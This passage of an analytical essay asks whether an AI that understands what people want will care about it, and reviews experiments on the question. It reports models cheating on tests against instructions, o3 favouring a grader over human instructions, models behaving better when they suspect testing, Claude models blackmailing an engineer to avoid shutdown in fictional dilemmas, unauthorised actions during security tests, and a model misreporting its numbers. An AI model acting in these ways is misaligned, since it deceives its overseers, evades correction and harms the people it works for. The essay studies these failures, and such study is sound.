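But the design does not determine which constraints a system has or how strong they are. The seven billion people include con artists, who find their victims' wishes useful to know but are not constrained by them. o3 is also a neural network, and it took the kernel shortcut even though it could recognise that the user did not want this. Loosemore also needs the premise that training will make an AI give people's wishes more weight than anything it could gain by ignoring them.

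His defenders could add that an AI given to such crazy plans would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became powerful, so its developers would repair or abandon it. This is reasonable for flaws that show up early, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example works well until it can make smiley faces out of molecules.

### An AI that already wants to obey

A much better defence of Loosemore gives up the idea that understanding a directive makes an AI care about it. Developers could build an AI that aims from the start to obey the directive "be friendly to people" and that separately learns what the directive means. It might begin with a crude idea of friendliness and improve it over the years. The AI would not need a new motive each time it learned more about friendliness, just as a nurse who wants her patients to be comfortable does not need one each time she discovers something that makes them so.

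Bensinger replies that the builders would first have to put the directive into code. The defender can accept this but deny that the builders would need a complete definition of friendliness, because the AI's aim only has to refer to whatever the directive turns out to mean. The builders could test how well the AI understood ordinary language during development, before they gave it much power.

This argument is valid, but it depends on the AI's goal referring to the right thing. Suppose the AI at first identifies friendliness by smiles and statements of approval. Training might give it the aim of doing whatever "friendly" means, or the aim of producing smiles and approval. Either way, it would eventually learn exactly what people mean by the word, but this would change its behaviour only if it had the first aim. Hibbard tried to get an AI with that aim by replacing hard-wired recognition with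 continued learning. The defence shows that such an AI would need no extra motive, but leaves open how likely developers are to produce one.

### Reasoning about one's own goals

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that an AI might reach ethics by working out what its own goals are. His example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so Petersen, like Bostrom, thinks that an AI with a complex final goal will have to learn what that goal is.

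It seems impossible for an AI to revise its final goal by learning, a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises the goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason must have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the revision is arbitrary and the AI has not learned anything. An end wanted for itself stops the regress of ends, but there then seems to be no standard by which to correct that end.

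Petersen answers that the AI can use coherence as its standard. It adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and treats none of them as beyond revision. Coherence rules out a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, for example, but Petersen considers coherence too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people learn final goals this way too, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth and cheer above money.

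The route from coherence to ethics is longer:

1. A superintelligence with a complex final goal will learn it by making its goals and beliefs coherent.
2. Coherence requires its goals to fit those of its future selves.
3. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant.
4. So its goals must also fit those of its predecessors, including its human designers and, through them, other people.
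5. Making one's goals fit everybody's goals is ethical reasoning.
6. So the superintelligence will be ethical.

To support line 2, Petersen borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like the man in Parfit's example, Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

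In Petersen's account, the AI's reasoning determines its final goals, so once it has finished reasoning there is no gap between its conclusion and its motives. He does not rely on motivational internalism, since he never says that the AI will judge that it ought to respect people and that this judgement will move it. He also declines to rely on Korsgaard's view that being a coherent agent is enough to make one ethical. Allan Gibbard objects to Korsgaard's view on the grounds that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

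What Petersen does need is an AI whose reasoning can change its final goals. His model is a design that Bostrom discusses, in which the AI considers many possible utility functions *U* and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

value of an outcome = Σ P(*U* is right) × *U*(outcome)

The probabilities depend on a criterion for what makes a utility function right, which the designers have to supply. Evidence about the designers' wishes will change what the AI pursues if the criterion is what they wanted, but may change nothing if the criterion is resemblance to a sample paperclip. Petersen admits that it is a mystery how anyone could specify a detailed criterion.

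Line 4 infers a requirement on the AI's goals from a fact about its origins. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry out its plans or wreck them. That reason does not apply to its predecessors, who have already acted. The AI could discover that its designers wanted useful paperclips and treat this as a historical fact, much as people treat what natural selection "intended".

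Petersen could reply that an AI still working out its goal has no settled goal from which to dismiss its developers' goals. That is fair, but the AI could still make its goals coherent without adopting the developers' wishes. The argument would be much stronger if developers made their intentions the standard by which the AI learns its goal. It would then resemble an assistance game and would not need the claims about personal identity.

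Petersen is not very confident in his own argument. He makes an exception for AIs whose goals are simple enough to specify completely, and he gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He notes that each claim may be plausible while all of them together are considerably less so. If six independent claims were each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 per cent.

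### What Barnett claimed about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* takes GPT-4's good judgement as evidence that human values are easier to specify than MIRI expected. The post does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, so it does not infer motivation from understanding. A reader who took GPT-4's answers to ethical questions as proof that it would act on them would be making an inference that Barnett does not make.

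Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes getting those values into an AI's preferences harder and more dangerous. He makes the same point in a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his essay about wishing one's mother out of a burning building. Barnett answered that he had never claimed Yudkowsky thought such predictions would be hard for a superintelligence.

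Another commenter suggested that they might disagree about how small a target human values are. If those values are complicated, training is unlikely to hit them by chance, but language models may have made them easier to describe, because a short piece of code could now "ask GPT what's good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary.

If a model has roughly a million concepts, 20 bits of information are enough to pick out any one of them, however long its definition would be. Picking out "what people value" would then take 20 bits, but picking out "what gets a high score" might take 20 bits too. The model's concepts make the right goal shorter to state, but they don't make training favour it over other goals that are just as short.

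One reply compared Barnett's short description to an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, but nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone would lack context and could not keep up, whereas developers could build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. This is an advantage as long as the system acts on the model's answers.

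Bensinger asked how, concretely, a better grasp of language would make powerful AI safer. Someone suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. This could help people learn what motivates a system, though it would not give the system better motives. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should put a model's picture of ordinary moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it aims such as having a low impact on the world. He said the training text lacked such aims because people do not have those values. Another commenter answered that people do write about such aims.

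How much GPT-4 should change anyone's mind depends largely on the relative difficulty of two problems, getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal and choosing the right goal. In Barnett's admittedly rough account of MIRI's view, the first makes up about 99 per cent of the total difficulty and the second 1 per cent. If so, even a perfect solution to the second problem, specifying values, would remove only about 1 per cent of the difficulty, whereas it would remove half if the two problems were equally hard.

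Several commenters also questioned the assumption that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One asked what anyone knew about its inner workings that would justify such confidence. This is a good challenge, because the claim that GPT-4 doesn't care is also a claim about motivation, and it needs evidence too. Another commenter thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the worry had always been whether powerful AIs would do so robustly.

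### Learning knowledge and values together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn from human writing, which expresses people's values along with their knowledge. A model produces plausible continuations of a text, and what is plausible depends on what writers consider right as well as what they consider true. After the words "Killing innocent people is", for example, "evil" is far more probable than "OK". Heylighen thinks that a very intelligent model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would have zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material.

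Heylighen's claim about where a model's motives come from is empirical, so it doesn't confuse understanding with motivation. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so the claim doesn't refute it. But if Heylighen is right, the thesis is a poor guide to the systems people are actually building.

The claim is fairly plausible for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even there, Heylighen seems too optimistic about the text. Crime novels and court records are full of plans for murder and theft, which he considers highly unlikely to appear in human documents. A model has to be able to continue these documents too, so a suitable prompt can make a wicked continuation plausible. Heylighen accepts that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards.

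Reinforcement learning then changes which outputs are probable. If a dishonest shortcut succeeds often enough in training, it can become the model's most probable next step, regardless of what most writers would have thought of it. Heylighen himself regards reward hacking as a real problem.

One of his own examples counts against his argument. He imagines a model that tries to save a user from being fired by searching for incriminating information about the user's boss, to use as blackmail. He says developers can prevent this by training the model to reject such steps, and they probably can in many cases. But if the model's intelligence already excluded plans that people find repugnant, it would not need the extra training.

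A very low probability of harm at each step can also add up to a large one when an AI takes many steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful, a task of 10,000 steps would include at least one harmful step about 63 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model might notice and correct a bad one. Even so, Heylighen needs evidence about long tasks as well as single sentences.

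Heylighen's second argument is that an AI that did pursue one goal above everything else could not be very intelligent. It would face the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. He concludes that an intelligent agent needs many learned values to pick out what is relevant, and that these would limit its pursuit of any single goal.

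Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because computers play it better than any person with the single goal of winning. They use learned or programmed estimates of which positions are promising, so they don't have to examine every sequence of moves, and these estimates serve the goal of winning without moderating it. Heylighen could correctly answer that the real world is far more open-ended than chess, and an AI may well need a rich sense of relevance to act in it. But knowing what is relevant to people is different from giving it weight. He also says that no agent could ever list and eliminate every possible obstacle to its goal, but an agent would not have to do this to remove a particular obstacle. For example, o3 disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on without first listing everything else that might go wrong.

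Developers could test the central claim by training several copies of one language model towards different aims and then comparing their abilities. If knowledge and values are as inseparable as Heylighen thinks, the copies with bad aims should become noticeably less capable, or the training should fail to change their aims.

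## What trained models show about knowing an intent and acting on it

Experimenters can also measure what a model understands about a request separately from what it does. o3 answered that its kernel shortcut did not fit the user's intention, but only when METR asked afterwards. Such answers don't show how a model acts when the intention is stated during the task, so METR also tested putting it in the prompt.

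### Stating the intention in advance

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for five versions of a prompt. Rogero wrote the report for MIRI, which has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous, but most of the report's figures come from other organisations.

| What METR added to the prompt | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
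| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 per cent, as they would be if METR ran each version 20 times. In that case, 80 and 70 per cent differ by only two runs, and the table is weak evidence that any wording helped or hurt. It is much stronger evidence that no wording came close to stopping the cheating. The 95 per cent rate does not prove that the model knew the designer would object, because it may have tried to comply with the request about the designer but misjudged which methods the designer would accept.

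Models were still cheating on tests in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. It later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A model might look up an answer without realising that anyone minded, so this last figure doesn't show whether the model knew it was acting against anyone's intent. Rogero reports more telling cases, in which models refer to an instruction not to cheat in their written reasoning and then ignore it.

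An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research separates knowing an intent from acting on it more cleanly. The researchers trained o3 to hold beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program preferred. They then tested how it acted when human instructions and the grader conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as its training progressed. If the beliefs took hold, ignorance of what people wanted cannot explain the result. In terms of the three-part agent, the researchers supplied the beliefs, and training moved the value function V towards the score.

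Nobody could have learned of o3's preference for the grader from a regress argument. Of the four claims that people use Carroll to support, only the prediction that advanced AI will be indifferent to what people want is about what training produces. The preference is some evidence for that prediction. It also fits the warning by Yudkowsky and Soares that training rewards behaviour without settling the motive, and it poses a difficulty for Heylighen's view that models absorb human values along with human knowledge. However, the researchers set up the conflicts on purpose, and we can't infer from the result how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use or how a model with different training would resolve them.

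### A rule about being tested

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how the company wants them to behave and why. One of its rules is that Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Experimenters can compare this rule with how Claude behaves.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that offered an obvious way to cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Without the line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. With the line, it cheated in 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

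The added line contains only information, with no order or reason to be honest, so Fable 5.2 must already have been able to tell the shortcut from honest work and to avoid it. The cloud agent also changed its choice when a belief affected something its decision rule took into account. It is less clear what Fable 5.2 took into account. It may cheat less when it expects someone to notice, or it may read the line as a hint that the method matters as well as the result.

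Across a benchmark that peralice helps build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30 per cent. When peralice first read the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. In fact, the model had reported using numbers that differed slightly but importantly from those in its code.

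Anthropic has looked for the same sensitivity inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found signs, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

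*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to 8 per cent. A perfect score can therefore overstate how much a model's conduct has improved, which matters for the training results that follow.

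### Training on advice, documents and stories

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is reading a company's emails and learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmail him. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. These models had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the tests.

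Models that chose blackmail sometimes noted the objection to it. In one transcript, the model writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail". It goes ahead because its instructions were to serve American interests and it could not do that after being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did the right thing. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, a surprisingly small drop given how closely the training resembled the test. They then regenerated the responses with an extra instruction, such as to act openly and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the assistant still made the right choice but also discussed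 its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A very different set of transcripts produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these transcripts, the user has the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's computer security wonders whether to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. Claude helps him think it through but leaves the decision to him and his colleagues. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and Claude does nothing except reply.

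| Training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like cases, right choice only | 22% | 15% |
| Test-like cases, with ethical reasoning | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times the data | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, and stories (blackmail test only) | 65% | 19% |

Models trained on the advice also did better on a broader set of automated audits than models trained on test-like cases. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5, unlike Claude Opus 4.5, was trained on test-like cases. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

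To make the documents and stories, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other ordinary-looking texts about its constitution, and fiction in which AIs behave admirably. They trained a base model on these, then gave it a modest amount of general chat training. The stories were not about blackmail, and many only showed an AI keeping calm in a difficult conversation. The improvement lasted when they then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning.

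A shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on cases like the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere, and the later models' scores are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is probably what happened to o3.

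### Whether the reasons did the work

During the test, the advice, the stories and the extra instructions were absent, and only the changes that training had made to the networks remained. So the models refrained from blackmail because training on text that contained justifications had changed their dispositions, not because someone had just presented them with a justification. This is consistent with Carroll's lesson, which covers only stored statements.

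The justifications may still have affected which dispositions the models acquired. The best evidence is the comparison between 15 and 3 per cent. Both sets of transcripts ended in the right choice, but the more effective set contained more reasoning about ethics. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone.

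Another explanation is that the model learns a character from the text rather than an argument. The stories about staying calm contain no argument against blackmail, yet adding them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the name doesn't change the reasons against sabotage. An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by training on the same choices, in the same thoughtful tone, but with bad arguments. If misbehaviour fell just as far, the quality of the justification would have made no difference. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

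Kutasov and colleagues found that the same instruction can have opposite effects in a prompt and in training. A model told in its prompt to stop at nothing behaves worse. But when they trained a model on well-behaved responses preceded by this instruction, it behaved better than it otherwise would have. Rogero describes a related technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that if it learns to cheat there, it is less likely to misbehave in other ways. If models simply came to accept such sentences and act on them, both techniques should do harm.

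There is less evidence about the effect of giving a model reasons in a prompt, without any training. When METR appealed to Alzheimer's research and asked the model to take no shortcuts, it cheated as often as when METR only asked it not to reward hack. An informal test described in *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026) had a better result. Its writer told models to turn off coloured text when running commands, and in another version added that the colour codes waste tokens, the units of text that a model processes. By the writer's rough figures, models forgot the instruction in a few per cent of cases without the explanation and in one or two per cent with it.

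Forgetting an instruction differs from cheating, because the models in the informal test seem to have had no incentive to use coloured text, whereas a shortcut in METR's task offered a higher score. A reason may help a model apply an instruction it is already disposed to follow, which is what Ryle's pupil had trouble doing, but do little against a disposition that training has rewarded. Two small comparisons are hardly enough to establish this.

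Kutasov and colleagues also found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately blackmailed less often, and they infer that the models had absorbed some of its content rather than just memorising it. The inference is reasonable, but larger amounts of training text improved both recall and conduct, so the correlation does not show that knowing the rules caused the better behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This gap remained even in Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently describe Claude's values without describing the same values as its own.

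### Narrow and broad effects of training

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gives a more pessimistic summary of alignment training at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that the training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is less contradictory than it seems. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on test-like cases, and they chose to write about their other methods because those generalised surprisingly well. Lindsey's remark, made seven months later, is a general judgement about many attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some support for the optimistic side. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception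 and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already had good benchmarks for all ten failures, so these results do not show how well training works against failures that nobody can yet measure.

Poor generalisation also complicates the slogan that an AI "knows, but doesn't care". Rogero cites an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat in training and then began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Such a model would seem to care about what people wanted in a casual chat, but might not during a long programming job. The three-part agent has the same value function in every situation, but a trained network may not.

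### What the model judged while it acted

All this evidence can be interpreted another way. A model that says "this was not intended" when asked may have formed that judgement only after reading the question and the record of its own work. In that case, when it acted, it had either not considered whether the action was intended or had reached a different conclusion, so it did not knowingly disregard the intent.

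Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some support to a different possible conclusion. It discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. One is "motivated reasoning", in which what someone wants influences what they conclude. A model might conclude that a forbidden step is allowed because taking it would help finish the task. In a benchmark that Rogero cites, the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cheating episodes, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The other alignment problem is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which does not require the model to persuade itself that those actions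 are allowed.

The rival reading fails for some individual runs. The agent in *Tmax*, for example, wrote that its solution was a cheat before submitting it, although it then found an excuse in the wording of the instructions. METR (2025) found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. But a capable model may not need to write anything down to recognise that a user would object to a shortcut. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and says that investigations of misconduct often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

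Researchers can look in a network's internal activity for signs that it knows an action is illicit. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that discovered an exploit and called it "sneaky". As it did so, internal features that researchers associate with hidden access and malicious software became active. This suggests the model represented the exploit as illicit at the time. The evidence is not conclusive, since a security engineer repairing a system also thinks about malicious software.

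An easier test would be to ask the model, just before it acts, whether the user would want its next action. If it answered correctly and then cheated as often as before, the rival interpretation would be much less plausible. If it cheated less, then it had probably not been making that judgement, or not using it, until asked. METR came close to this test when it asked the model to use only intended methods. The request did not reduce cheating, but METR did not record what the model thought the designer intended.

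If the rival reading is right about most cases, then in some simple oversights the model would have done what people wanted if it had kept that in mind. The rival reading is less reassuring where the model's judgement disappears whenever a higher score is available, because something other than the model's understanding then determines when the model uses that understanding.

### Benchmarks of what users mean

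Most of these experiments test for cheating on programming tasks or for spectacular misconduct. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposes benchmarks for ordinary requests. They would judge agents by the standard courts apply to people, which is whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. An agent may misread the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when someone asks for coffee. Or it may deliver exactly what the user wanted but do damage on the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a flight.

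Each task would contain a tempting misreading or an unauthorised shortcut, and testers would run it in a sealed copy of a real system with tools that the agent could misuse. Some tasks would have no honest solution. The score would depend on the agent's worst behaviour and how much harm it would have caused. Testers would repeat the tasks with different limits on what the agent was free to do. They would also have to penalise agents that stall or ask endless questions, because an agent could otherwise score well by doing nothing.

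Such a benchmark would still not measure understanding separately from conduct. Suppose two agents each fail 20 of 100 tasks. Testers could ask a copy of each agent, in a separate run, which of the available plans the user would accept. If one copy answered wrongly on 18 of the 20 tasks its agent had failed, and the other copy on only 2, the agents would need different remedies despite having the same score. The copies' answers would show only what the agents were able to understand, so the rival reading would apply here too.

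A critic in EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) thinks the proposal measures the wrong thing. The critic says people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and the real problem is that users give agents vague instructions and far more power than the job requires. In the critic's view, a better benchmark would measure how often an agent at the limit of its authority takes a consequential step without seeking approval.

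An agent that asks before it deletes the backups protects the user whether it has misread her or is indifferent to what she meant. But it must recognise that deleting the backups is the kind of step that needs approval. The critic admits that it is very hard to separate such steps from harmless ones, and says that nobody can rely on a model to know what is reasonable. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 may do, could also ask for approval on the benchmark but not in real use. The critic therefore also wants the surrounding system to restrict what the agent can do, since an agent without access to the backups cannot delete them, whatever it understands or wants.
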